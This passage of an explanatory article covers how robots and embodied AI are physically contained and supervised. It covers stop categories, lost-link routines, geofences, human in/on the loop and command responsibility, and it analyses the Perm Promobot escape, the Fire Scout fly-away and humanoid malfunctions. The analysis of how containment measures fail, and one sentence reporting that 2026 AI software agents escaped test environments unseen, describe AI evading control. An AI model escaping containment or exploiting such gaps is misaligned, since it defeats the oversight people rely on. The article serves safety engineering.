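# Restraining and supervising powerful robots: barriers, monitoring and who decides what they may do

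## How robots are held back, and who answers for them

Robots can injure people by striking them, crushing them or falling on them, and some robots carry weapons. Most of the methods for restraining robots were developed for factory arms. Engineers, regulators and armed forces now apply them to embodied AI systems, which are machines with sensors, a computer that chooses actions and a body that carries them out, such as humanoids, driverless cars and armed drones. Containment means keeping a robot inside a permitted place or range of motion, whether or not its software behaves as intended. Supervision means having people watch a robot who can correct or stop it in time. Somebody also decides whether the robot may do the job at all, and a court will not always hold that person responsible if the job goes wrong.

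A robot may be easier to stop than software, which can run in many places at once. It has one location, a speed that anyone can measure and a battery that runs down, so a locked door or a few hours' wait may be enough. But the harm a robot does can be harder to undo, because an engineer can't repair a crushed hand from a backup, as they often can with damage done by software.

### Fences, tethers and limits on motion

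The oldest restraint on robots is the fence. The US workplace regulator OSHA, in its *Technical Manual*, describes the usual factory cell as a robot arm inside a barrier, with a gate whose switch stops the arm when someone opens it, or with light curtains, pressure mats or laser scanners that detect a person coming in. Other devices limit the movement of the arm itself. OSHA calls everything the arm could reach the maximum space, and the part that limiting devices leave to it the restricted space. The restricted space ends where the arm comes to rest after a limiting device has triggered, so the danger zone includes the distance the arm coasts. OSHA's definition requires a limiting device to work independently of the robot's control program, so a bug in the program cannot carry the arm past it.

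ISO (2025) issued the current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, in February 2025. It lists mechanical, electromechanical, software-based and dynamic ways of limiting motion. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults, conditions that can't be assumed on pavements or in living rooms. For a machine that walks or flies, a tether can partly replace a fence. A strap from an overhead frame catches a humanoid if it falls during tests, and a cable limits how high a drone can climb.

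Where people and robots have to share a space, engineers limit speed and force instead. OSHA describes two main techniques. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows and then stops as a worker approaches, at a distance engineers calculate beforehand. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch the worker, but only gently. The installer measures the force and pressure of each foreseeable contact and compares them with limits for that part of the body, which are meant to prevent pain. The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away or is trapped against something solid, and the installer has to prevent any contact with the face, temples and throat. Even a robot that lifts only 3 kg can be dangerous, for example if it is holding a blade.

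Speed matters so much because kinetic energy grows with its square (E = ½mv²). *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from an IEEE study group, gives current humanoids an average weight of 66 kg and an average height of 163 cm. At 250 mm per second, the maximum OSHA gives for a robot while a worker programs it from inside the fence, such a machine carries about 2 joules. At 3 metres per second, a run, it carries about 300. It also stores energy by standing up. If its centre of mass is about 80 cm above the floor, a fall releases up to roughly 500 joules, however slowly the robot was walking. A speed limit that removes much of the danger of an arm on a fixed base therefore leaves a good deal of the danger of a humanoid, because the humanoid can still fall.

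### Stopping, and what counts as stopped

A machine's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects a person too close. An emergency stop is a control that a person uses to bring the machine to a safe state at once. Microsoft's safety rules for robots require both in every robot cell, and the company wants the emergency stop to be independent.

Engineers classify how a machine comes to rest using three stop categories from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. In category 0, the power goes off at once. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, describes this as an uncontrolled stop in which every joint brakes as hard as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. In category 1, the motors keep their power while they bring the arm to rest along its path, then lose it once the arm is still.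 Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on so that the motors can hold the arm in position.

Universal Robots uses category 0 for faults and breached safety limits, category 1 for the emergency stop, and category 2 for the protective stop when someone steps into the cell. Using category 0, the crudest stop, for faults makes sense because a controlled stop needs a working controller, and the controller may not work after a fault.

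Sources disagree about category 2 stops. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, rules them out for stopping a robot in a dangerous situation and reserves them for changes of operating mode. OSHA accepts them with workers present if a safety function monitors the standstill and triggers an immediate stop at any movement. The two positions are probably closer than they look, because powered motors next to a person are hazardous mainly when nothing independent checks that they stay still.

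The right category depends on the machine's safe state, the condition it should fall back to when something fails. Cutting power is safe for a parked arm, but an electromagnet holding a steel plate over a walkway would drop the plate. Cutting power can also be dangerous for legged robots. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warn users of its RBQ robot that the app's emergency button cuts power to all motors without locking the legs, and that the robot can still slide, roll or fall on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor.

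A humanoid therefore needs a stop that keeps it balanced, and balance takes power. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "minimum risk condition" from the car industry, where the standard example is a self-driving car that pulls over to the roadside. For their humanoid, this condition is a standing pose with both feet flat on the ground and the arms raised alongside the body. Whether a fallback controller can get the robot there depends on what the robot was doing when someone pressed the stop button. For any state x of the robot, they define V(x) as the probability that the fallback controller, starting from x, reaches the final pose within a set time without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint on the way. The state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least some threshold α. They train a neural network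 in simulation, and it then estimates V while the robot works. When the estimate drops below α, the network triggers the stop automatically, before the robot reaches a state from which no stop would succeed. They confine the method to a known task in a known environment.

Sometimes a humanoid robot can no longer stop upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, argue that forcing an upright stop in the middle of a fast run or a jump can be worse than a controlled fall. They tested a learned stopping controller on a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, starting it from 179,650 postures and movements recorded from people. It stopped upright in 96.4% of cases and fell in about 6,400. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined at higher speeds.

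Long and colleagues add a decision rule that permits the upright stop only when two separate estimates both favour it. Otherwise, it switches the joints to damping, so that the robot sinks to the ground. The rule approved 3.89% of the attempts that were bound to fail, and 99.78% of its approvals ended well. If both figures describe the same set of trials, the rule must also have sent to the floor roughly a third of the robots that could have stopped upright. That may be the right trade-off in an empty hall, but it is much less obvious next to a toddler.

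Certification still lags behind all of this. Prather and Keller point out that under most safety standards, stopping a machine must not create new hazards, but a humanoid may have to step sideways or throw out an arm to stop without falling. The standards also rate safety functions by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. That measure suits a part such as a relay, which works until it breaks, but a robot can lose its balance even when every component is working. Prather and Keller found no standard test for balance.

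### When the operator is out of reach

All the stops described so far depend on a command reaching the machine. Lost link is the loss of the radio or data connection between a robot and its operator. People in aviation have thought about it longest, because an aircraft cannot simply halt where it is. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observed in its notice *N 8900.227* (2013) that an aircraft without a pilot aboard relies heavily on its control link. Under the definition in the agency's glossary, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)*, an aircraft that loses its link will perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". For small drones, that usually means hovering, flying home or landing, according to CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*.

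Larger aircraft need a fuller plan. *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, part of the FAA's instructions to air traffic controllers, lists what it should contain: a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, communication procedures, and places to end the flight if recovery is impossible. Controllers receive the plan so they can move other traffic out of the way, which works only if the aircraft follows it. Law Insider's *Fly-away definition* uses the term "fly-away" for an aircraft that has lost its link and also departs from its programmed procedure. The operator can no longer control such an aircraft, and controllers can no longer use the plan to predict where it will go.

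A geofence is a boundary set in software that a robot is programmed not to cross. A boundary on a permit, by contrast, binds the operator and does not act on the robot itself. Under Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, operators would need approval for the area in which they fly and would have to take off from sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The FAA sent the final text for White House review on 10 July 2026, according to Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. A geofence works only while the drone can determine its position. If the geofence runs on the same computer and uses the same position signal as the rest of the flight software, one fault can disable both. Such a geofence is not containment in the strict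 sense, and it lacks the independence that OSHA expects of a limiting device on a factory arm.

Live monitoring is the safeguard that depends most on people. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that current US rules for most commercial drones require a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the aircraft in view throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. Part 108 would replace this visual monitoring with supervision by an organisation. Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* describes a flight coordinator with tactical oversight and, above the coordinator, an operations supervisor with final authority over the fleet. Drones would also have to comply with Remote ID, an electronic number plate.

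Logs are useful for investigating an accident afterwards, but they do not restrain the robot while it is moving. Investigators use them to find out what the sensors registered, what the computer commanded and when the operator reacted. Without the times of these events, nobody can tell whether the brake failed or the operator reacted too late.

### In the loop and on the loop

A robot has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person intervenes. The same factory arm can run either way. A worker who programs the arm from inside the fence is in the loop, because the arm moves only while the worker holds a three-position switch, called an enabling device, in its middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go of the switch or clenches it, since a frightened person is likely to do one or the other. When the arm later runs automatically,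 the same worker is on the loop, standing outside the fence within reach of the emergency stop.

The Altius drones of the US arms company Anduril are a military case. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop": the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself while a person supervises. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described a tighter practice, in which the drone finds a possible target and the operator decides whether to attack or abort. That puts the operator in the loop. (US policy has its own categories for weapons, which only roughly match these two.)

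When the link to the human supervisor fails, a machine that needs approval for each action does not act, but one that acts unless someone objects carries on because no objection can reach it. Its designers can give it a different instruction for that case.

Being on the loop also takes time. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and press the button, and then the machine has to stop. If all this takes longer than the time left before the harm, the supervisor can at best prevent the next one. Long and colleagues cite a system that predicts a humanoid's fall a little over 400 milliseconds ahead. A person waiting for a signal with a finger on the button needs about half that time just to press it, and someone who must first work out what is happening and then reach for the button needs far longer. If the person hesitates for one second, a robot moving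 at 2 metres per second travels two metres. Supervising several machines at once is harder still, because the operator's attention is divided among them, and Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under one human operator.

When a robot acts too fast for a person to intervene, designers can let it trigger its own protective stop, slow it down enough for a person to react, or have a person make the decision before it sets off. Each option sets what the robot may do unsupervised, and somebody must have the authority to choose.

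### Command authority and command responsibility

Command responsibility is easily confused with command authority. Command authority is the power to decide whether, where and within what limits a system operates, and it is settled before the machine moves. Command responsibility is a legal doctrine that holds superiors criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the superiors failed to prevent or punish. It applies after a crime, under conditions set by the law of war.

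According to Just Security, the Altius drone could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon by some technical measures, but the company's design and the users' operating procedure require a person's consent for it to act. Someone could remove that requirement without building a new aircraft. Authority over civilian robots is spread more widely and carries a different kind of liability. In an American factory, the firm that installs a robot must make sure there is a risk assessment, and the employer approves the safeguards. The employer remains legally responsible for keeping the workplace safe, even if the installer made the mistake.

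Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander may be liable for a massacre he never ordered, because he knew of it and punished nobody. But the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone is not a person and cannot commit one. A commander with full authority over a machine that kills the wrong people may therefore fall outside the doctrine. Some writers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and the drones hunt them down one at a time, in a way that breaks the laws of war. The commander who approved the target plainly had the authority to launch, but Just Security considers it unclear, and still under debate,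 whether command responsibility would apply.

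## Robots that left their test sites: Perm in 2016 and the US Navy's Fire Scout in 2010

In June 2016 a customer-service robot rolled out of a test ground in the Russian city of Perm and stopped in a road. In August 2010 an uncrewed US Navy helicopter on a test flight in Maryland lost contact with its operators and flew 23 miles in the general direction of Washington. Neither machine is known to have hurt anyone. Ordinary restraints should have contained them, a closed gate in Perm and a programmed return to base in Maryland, but neither worked.

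### The open gate in Perm

The Russian company Promobot makes robots of the same name, which answer questions, give directions and advertise products at events. According to the company's account, published in translation by the culture blog Laughing Squid, engineers were testing whether a new model could move about without anyone controlling it. One of them, on his way to work, opened the site gates and forgot to close them. The robot detected no obstacle, left the site, travelled 50 metres and stopped on the roadway when its battery ran out. About 40 minutes passed before the staff found out.

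The Perm robot, which the press said had escaped, probably left because its navigation software treated an open gate as clear ground. Software that steers a robot around obstacles is designed to prevent collisions. It treats a closed gate as an obstacle, but it has no information about where the site ends unless someone adds a map that marks the boundary. The software in Perm may well have worked as its engineers intended.

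Accounts differ on how much the robot disrupted traffic. The Next Web reported a traffic jam of nearly 30 minutes, while The Washington Post (2016) reported that the robot blocked traffic for about an hour. Promobot's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, mentioned only a small jam and one call to the police when he spoke to Digital Trends. The Washington Post describes a witness's video in which a policeman guards the robot while cars swerve around it, so traffic was moving at that point.

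The time it took the staff to react matters more than the length of the jam. Newser's *Robot Makes a Run for It From Russian Lab* (2016) reports that the robot was back in the laboratory after 40 minutes, but the company said 40 minutes passed before anyone noticed it was missing. Even at a slow half metre per second, a robot covers 50 metres in under two minutes. If the company's account is right, the robot had probably been standing in the road for at least half an hour before its owners looked for it.

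Within days, Nina Zipkin wrote in the magazine Entrepreneur that some people doubted the robot's escape was an accident. *Skynet and the death penalties for robots* (2016), published by the electronics trade site Evertiq, relayed reports that the company had recharged and reprogrammed the robot, a unit called IR77, and that it had headed for the exit again. Kivokurtsev told a Russian news site that the company might have to destroy it. The Evertiq article also raised the possibility that the whole thing was a clever stunt.

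The talk of destroying the robot is hard to believe. If a robot keeps heading for the door, the company can shut the door, give the robot a software boundary or reinstall its software. Scrapping one robot would also leave any software fault in the others. This later part of the story therefore suggests a stunt. The company also had a motive, since it sells robots that attract attention, and this one attracted it far beyond Russia. Nearly everything known about how the robot got out comes from the company. But people often forget to close gates, a stunt that blocks a road and brings the police is risky, and the company's story makes its own staff look careless. The video and the policeman confirm that the robot stood in the road, but not how it got there. It remains unclear whether the company staged the escape, and if it did, the Perm incident is not evidence about gates as barriers for robots.

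If the company's account is true, the gate was the only barrier, and it depended on one person remembering to close it. None of the accounts mentions a second fence, a geofence or an alarm. Nobody was watching the robot closely enough to see it leave, so nobody could have used an emergency stop, even if it had one. The robot stopped only because its battery ran out, which the company itself called lucky. With more charge, it would presumably have driven on. It stopped in a lane of traffic, where a stationary robot is itself a hazard.

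### The helicopter that did not turn back

The Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout is a reconnaissance helicopter that Northrop Grumman developed from a small crewed model by removing the cockpit. It weighs up to 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kg), according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. It can fly itself between programmed waypoints, and operators can override it by command, as the US Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2010) describes. The operators are therefore on the loop as long as their radio link works.

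On 2 August 2010 one of these helicopters was on a test flight at the Patuxent River naval air station. It was programmed to fly a route over Webster Field, an annex of the station, according to a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. About 75 minutes after take-off the operators lost contact with it. The helicopter should then have flown back to base on its own, but it veered northwest, FlightGlobal (2010) reported from the Navy's statement. It flew 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around the capital.

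The Navy said the helicopter never came closer to Washington than 40 miles. Its spokesman put the time without contact at about 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. Those figures imply an average speed of 46 to 69 miles per hour. Flying straight at that speed, the helicopter could have reached the city in another 35 to 52 minutes.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft not to follow its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws on reporting by Aviation Week, gives a more specific explanation. A command from the ground apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and it dropped the routine and flew on. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two nearly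 simultaneous events the computer handles first. The code may have let a new command cancel the return flight because a command normally means the link is working, which is sensible except in the rare case where the link dies immediately afterwards. This explanation is plausible but not official, as the Navy's published statement is less detailed.

While the operators tried to regain control, others had to plan in case they failed. Admiral James Winnefeld, who headed the joint US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, was watching from an operations centre. He later listed the options in CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*: let the helicopter fly over the capital region, let it run out of fuel and hope it came down in a farmer's field, or shoot it down, preferably not over houses. F-16 fighters were about to take off when news came that the operators had regained control. The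 CBS headline overstates the danger, however, since Winnefeld also said that the military was "not close" to shooting, according to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010).

The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field. Since the helicopter responded to the new station, the link problem was probably in the old station or its connection, not in the aircraft's radio. The failure to return was a separate fault, and the helicopter flew towards Washington only because both faults occurred.

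The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts, according to Security Magazine. It also wrote a software fix and imposed operating restrictions. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reported that flights were due to resume on 20 September, at Yuma in Arizona instead of Webster Field. By 18 November a Fire Scout was flying at Webster Field again, according to Shephard Media's *Fire Scout operates across the US*. The Department of Defense's report on the programme at the end of 2010 deals mostly with cost and schedule. Its summary omits the August flight and finds "no significant software issues at this time", but also says that another version of the software will be needed to correct deficiencies found in flight tests.

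Before the incident, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) had already called for more development testing of the data link in *Vertical Take-Off and Landing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (VTUAV) (Fire Scout)*. According to UAS Vision, the head of that office reported in June 2011 that the primary and secondary links still dropped out unexpectedly, even in good conditions. The Navy objected to how he scored the missions, and Rear Admiral William Shannon refused to accept that a five-minute dropout made a five-hour mission incomplete (Breaking Defense, 2011). That is a fair objection for reconnaissance, but containment depends on where the aircraft goes during the dropout, and at the speeds of August 2010 it would fly four to six miles in five minutes.

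### Which restraints held

The table takes the company's account of Perm as true.

| Restraint | Promobot in Perm | Fire Scout in Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Physical barrier | Failed: an engineer left the gate open | Missing: no fence can hold a helicopter in free flight |
| Boundary in the robot's software | Apparently missing | No account mentions one; if there was one, it failed |
| Automatic behaviour without an operator | Obstacle avoidance may have worked, but was not built to keep the robot on site | Failed: the aircraft did not carry out its programmed return |
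| People watching | Failed or missing: nobody noticed for about 40 minutes | Held: operators knew of the lost link and told the FAA |
| Remote stop or control | Never tested: nobody knew there was a reason to use it | First station failed, second station worked |
| Limited energy | Stopped the robot, by luck | Never tested: control returned before the fuel ran out |
| Outside help | Police came after the robot had stopped | Never tested: fighters were ready but had not taken off |
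| What ended the escape | A flat battery | A command from the second ground station |

When the Fire Scout's most important automatic safeguard failed, the Navy still had people who knew what was happening and a second way to reach the aircraft. In Perm, there was apparently nothing else to keep the robot out of traffic once it got through the gate.

### Checks for a test site

A test site needs a boundary that does not depend on one person. Of the two cases, only Perm supports this lesson, and the evidence is the company's own account, but factory operators learned it long ago. A switch on the gate, like the one on a factory robot's cell, would have stopped the Promobot as soon as the engineer drove in, or a spring could have closed the gate behind him. Before the first test, operators would do well to check the boundary by leaving the gate open on purpose and seeing whether the robot still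 stays inside. For aircraft, the nearest equivalent to a fence is empty land. Whatever its reason, the Navy restarted its Fire Scout flights at Yuma, in the Arizona desert, where a stray aircraft is a long way from the capital's restricted airspace.

The Fire Scout incident shows that lost-link behaviour needs testing in flight or in motion. The Navy pointed out that the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but flight hours are a poor test of a routine that runs only when the link fails. Even repeated link failures may not reveal a fault that depends on timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators send a command every 20 seconds on average and that the fault appears only if a command arrives within a particular tenth of a second. One lost link in 200 would then trigger it, and a team that cut the link ten times would have about a 95% chance of seeing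 no fault. To find such a fault, testers have to send commands just before, during and just after the cut, thousands of times in simulation and then some more in flight.

They also have to cut the link in every phase of a flight. An accident report by the US Air Force describes an MQ-9, a large armed drone, that lost its link three seconds after touching down. Its automatic routine for a link lost at high speed took over on the runway, and the accident cost the government 21.5 million dollars. In another case, over Afghanistan, an MQ-9 did not follow its lost-link procedure and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border, according to The Register. Perm adds nothing on this point, because the robot was supposed to be moving without an operator anyway. (For armed systems, US policy has a separate rule on lost communications.)

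The Fire Scout also provides the strongest evidence for a second means of control, because there it worked. The second station has to be independent of the first, with its own power, software and radio if possible. The link dropouts of 2011 show that a backup is useless if it fails along with the main link. The drone news site sUAS News asked in *Fire Scout on sight seeing trip* (2010) whether the aircraft had a kill switch. The Fire Scouts that the Navy sent to sea in 2011 did have a self-destruct timer, but the space bar on the operators' keyboard sometimes acted as the enter key, and aboard the USS Halyburton a headset cord pressed it and started the countdown.

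A means of ending a flight therefore needs protection against accidental use, and it works best while the operators can still choose where the aircraft comes down. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes a 2012 flight in which a Fire Scout could not lock on to its ship's landing system. The operators moved it a safe distance away and ended the flight over the sea, and the crew recovered the aircraft that night. Nobody could have done this from the first station on 2 August 2010, because an order to end the flight requires a working link, just as an order to return does.

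Both cases support limiting the energy a robot carries. A robot can travel no farther than its speed multiplied by the time its energy lasts. At half a metre per second, an hour's charge can take it 1.8 kilometres, while ten minutes' charge, which is enough for many tests, can take it only 300 metres. The Perm robot had such a limit by chance. The Fire Scout, by contrast, was designed for three hours of surveillance at 110 nautical miles from base, according to a later DOT&E report, so with a full tank it could easily have reached Washington. An aircraft's limit can't be as tight as a ground robot's, because it needs a reserve to get home safely.

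StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2017) reports that a hiker found a US Army RQ-7 drone, which had about nine hours' endurance, in remote mountains about a thousand kilometres away. It had apparently flown until its fuel ran out. Limiting a machine's energy supply limits how far it can go but doesn't control where it stops. The RQ-7 came down in the mountains and the Promobot stopped in front of cars, so energy limits can back up a boundary but can't replace one.

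An alarm when the robot crosses the boundary would have helped most in Perm, where it could have alerted staff within one or two minutes instead of 40. The Fire Scout case also supports quick detection. The operators knew at once that they had lost the link, and the helicopter's transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic controllers, was broadcasting the code for lost communications. AVweb reports that no other aircraft had to change course. In 2026 software agents at several AI companies also left their test environments, and security experts told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*) that the laboratories had lacked the controls to see it in real time. A robot is easier to detect because it crosses the boundary in one place, where a camera or a beam across the gateway can register it.

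An alarm is useful only if people still believe it. Slides from a flight-test safety workshop, published by the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, describe a drone crew that launched after six sensor warnings. The crew attributed the warnings to earlier work on the aircraft's electronics, and crews customarily ignored such warnings while ground crew were jostling the aircraft. No document listed this warning as a reason to stop a launch. The Fire Scout also produced too many warnings and cautions at one stage, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, though the programme later corrected this. A boundary alarm should therefore be rare and loud, and the test plan should specify in advance that it ends the test.

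Finally, someone responsible for the robot must be reachable when it escapes. This lesson rests mainly on the Fire Scout. The Navy's controllers stayed in touch with the FAA throughout, so the people watching the airspace knew whose aircraft it was and what was wrong with it. The air defence command, not the test team, would have decided whether to shoot it down, and Winnefeld had to weigh that decision within minutes. A test plan should name the person who can order the robot stopped, a deputy, and the outside authority that takes over if they fail. In Perm, a member of the public called the police, and a policeman guarded the robot while its owners, by their own account, did not yet know it was gone. A phone number on the robot's casing might have let someone alert them sooner.

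## Humanoid robots that operators struggled to stop, 2025 and 2026

Three humanoids were filmed thrashing about in 2025 and 2026 while their operators, a few steps away, had trouble stopping them. Unlike the robots in Perm and Maryland, which got away from the people in charge of them, these stayed where they were. The reports mention no injuries, but the clips are short and most of the explanations that circulated with them are guesses. In a lawsuit against the American robot maker Figure AI, a safety engineer describes the danger from inside the company and says he lost his job after warning about it.

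### Two robots on two cranes

The Chinese company Unitree makes the H1, a humanoid that costs about 90,000 dollars. It stands 180 cm tall, weighs 47 kg and can exert up to 360 newton-metres of torque at a joint, according to New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* Half a metre from the joint, this torque can produce a force of up to 720 newtons, about the weight of a 73 kg person.

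A video that spread on X from 4 May 2025 shows an H1 humanoid robot hanging from a crane in a factory, near two men. Without warning, it flails its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces the men back (Ngo, 2025, *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*). Notebookcheck's *Robot goes berserk* reports that nobody was hurt.

Accounts differ on how the incident ended. Ngo writes that one of the men regained control by adjusting the structure that held the robot up. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* claims that the robot had knocked over the computer controlling it and that only a complete power shutdown stopped it. This is a machine-written summary from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, and it describes the robot as "attacking" an engineer, which suggests that the robot chose a target. Ngo's account is probably more reliable because it describes the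 footage. Both accounts can be true if the man steadied the robot first and somebody then switched it off.

Unitree had not replied to New Atlas when the article appeared. New Atlas repeats a YouTube channel's theory that the stand held the robot by its head, which disrupted its balance sensing and made the software react to a fall that was not happening. New Atlas also suggests that someone may have run a program that did not execute as expected. The setting is uncertain too, since the YouTube channel places the scene at a public event.

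In July 2025 another H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane. It belonged to REK, a robot combat company that is developing ways for people to pilot fighting robots with virtual-reality headsets. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes how the robot swung about until the whole apparatus crashed to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians. In the recording, REK's Cix Liv asks his colleagues what they had run. He later said the cause was "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy here is a trained program that turns sensor readings into commands for the joints.

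Nobody has independently verified the July clip, and some viewers suspected a stunt. Liv did ask people to make it go viral so he could pay for repairs, and a robot-fighting company may well profit from a violent robot. But he blamed his own team, and his explanation makes technical sense.

The OECD's monitor has a separate entry for each event, but readers could easily mistake the two for conflicting accounts of one event. The entry quoted above fits the May event because it mentions a toppled computer and is set in China. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* says the crane collapsed, so it describes the REK robot. Ngo also states that the robot in the May video was a different unit.

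### On its back in Beijing

A humanoid robot collapsed and rolled around on the floor at a stand at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, held from 19 to 23 August 2026. Staff at the stand tried to bring it under control but failed. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported the incident on 20 August, relaying a video report from the Chinese portal Cnwest that was based on a visitor's footage. Chinese social media users compared the robot to a child whose parents have refused to buy a toy.

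English-language coverage attributes the malfunction to a reported failure of the robot's remote-control connection. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*, the robot then toppled onto its back and began to thrash. Several engineers tried to hold it down and appeared unable to switch it off right away. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* gives the same account, attributing it to "reports".

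The lost connection is the weakest part of this account. NDTV and Pulse Nigeria both embed posts on X from 20 August that make the claim, both of which use the word "reportedly" without naming a source. RIA Novosti, the outlet closest to the original Chinese report, does not mention a remote. The robot may also have fallen first, with the remote still working, and then thrashed because its software was trying to balance a body that was already on the floor.

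None of these reports names the maker, quotes an engineer from the stand, explains how the episode ended or establishes whether the robot had an emergency stop. One viewer quoted by NDTV concluded from the video that it had no off button, but the staff may have pressed one that did not work, or may not yet have reached it. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) does not settle these questions. It is dated 18 August, the day before the conference opened, and covers several machines together, including one that crashed into a barrier and one that broke at the waist.

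### Why a balancing robot is hard to stop

A standing humanoid is unstable in the way a pencil on its tip is unstable. If its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, a small tilt doubles about every fifth of a second until something corrects it. A sensor in the torso measures the tilt, the controller computes a torque, and the ankles and hips press the feet against the floor, which pushes the body back upright. A textbook controller for this job follows the rule

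u = K₁θ + K₂∫θ dt + K₃(dθ/dt)

where u is the torque, θ is the tilt from the vertical, and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants that the engineers choose. The first term depends on how far the robot leans and the last on how fast it is tipping. The middle term keeps growing for as long as the lean persists, which helps when the robot carries something heavy in one hand.

When the robot hangs from a crane at a slight lean, its feet have nothing to press against, so its ankles cannot correct the tilt. In an example with invented numbers, the lean is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), K₁ is 800 and K₂ is 400, in units that give newton-metres. The controller starts at 80 newton-metres and adds 40 every second, so after five seconds it commands 280. With its feet on the floor, the robot would have been upright long before then. In the air, the torque throws its legs about, and because nothing anchors the body,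 a leg that swings one way turns the torso the other way. The sensor registers this as a new tilt, which triggers another kick.

Many recent humanoids, apparently including REK's, run a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network may have no term that builds up over time, but its commands may be unreliable in situations it wasn't trained on. Engineers typically train it in simulation, and if the simulated robot always has the ground under its feet, the training doesn't prepare the network for the real robot hanging in the air. Lying down is equally unfamiliar to a network trained only to stand and walk, because the torso is tilted by 90 degrees, the feet carry no load, and the back and elbows press on the floor. In both situations, the network continues to issue commands many times a second.

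This explanation fits all three videos but has little direct evidence behind it. Among people with access to one of the robots, only Liv has offered it publicly, and none of the accounts cites a log from any of the machines. For the May robot, it rests on a guess by a YouTube channel. If the man in that video did settle the robot by adjusting its support, that would support the guess, because changing how the robot hung would change what its sensors measured.

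Software can check for such states before it drives the joints. If neither foot has carried weight for a set time, or the torso leans past a set angle, it can switch the joints to damping, so that the motors resist movement without causing any. The set time has to be longer than the robot's longest jump. RIA Novosti also reported in August 2026 on a robot shown in China that can jump up to two metres high. A jump that high lasts about 1.3 seconds, and a timer that allows for it would also let the robot thrash for more than a second. Engineers could avoid this by using the long timer only when the robot has received a command to jump.

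A robot on its feet poses the opposite difficulty, because it needs power to stop without falling. In the simplest model of walking, the centre of mass moves at speed v and constant height h above the ground. The robot can come to rest upright only if it puts its foot a distance of v√(h/g) ahead of that centre, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.5 metres per second and a height of 90 cm, the distance is about 45 cm. After someone presses the stop button, then, the robot still has to take a long step, which a category 0 stop would prevent. (ISO is drafting a standard for robots that have to balance actively.)

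Cutting the power would have been the right thing to do in all three videos, because each robot was hanging from a strap or lying on its back and could not have fallen. The operators struggled to get a stop command to the motors. In May, if the OECD's summary is right, the computer that controlled the robot had been knocked over. In Beijing, if the posts on X are right, the remote was dead. A switch on the robot's body needs no radio, but somebody has to reach past the limbs to press it. With a separate radio transmitter used only for stopping, the operators would not have needed the main controller or had to reach past the limbs.

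Another common solution is a heartbeat signal. The remote transmits several times a second, and the robot stops when the signal ceases. The Beijing robot would then have stopped when its remote died. But if losing the signal cuts the power, radio interference in a crowded exhibition hall could make a standing robot fall, perhaps onto a visitor. Designers may therefore prefer a robot that keeps trying to balance when it loses its remote, which is dangerous once the robot is on the floor. A standing robot that loses the signal should crouch or lower itself, and one that is already lying down should cut its own power.

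### How much distance people need

While a robot is stopping, the people around it depend on distance. The standard formula for the gap comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people:

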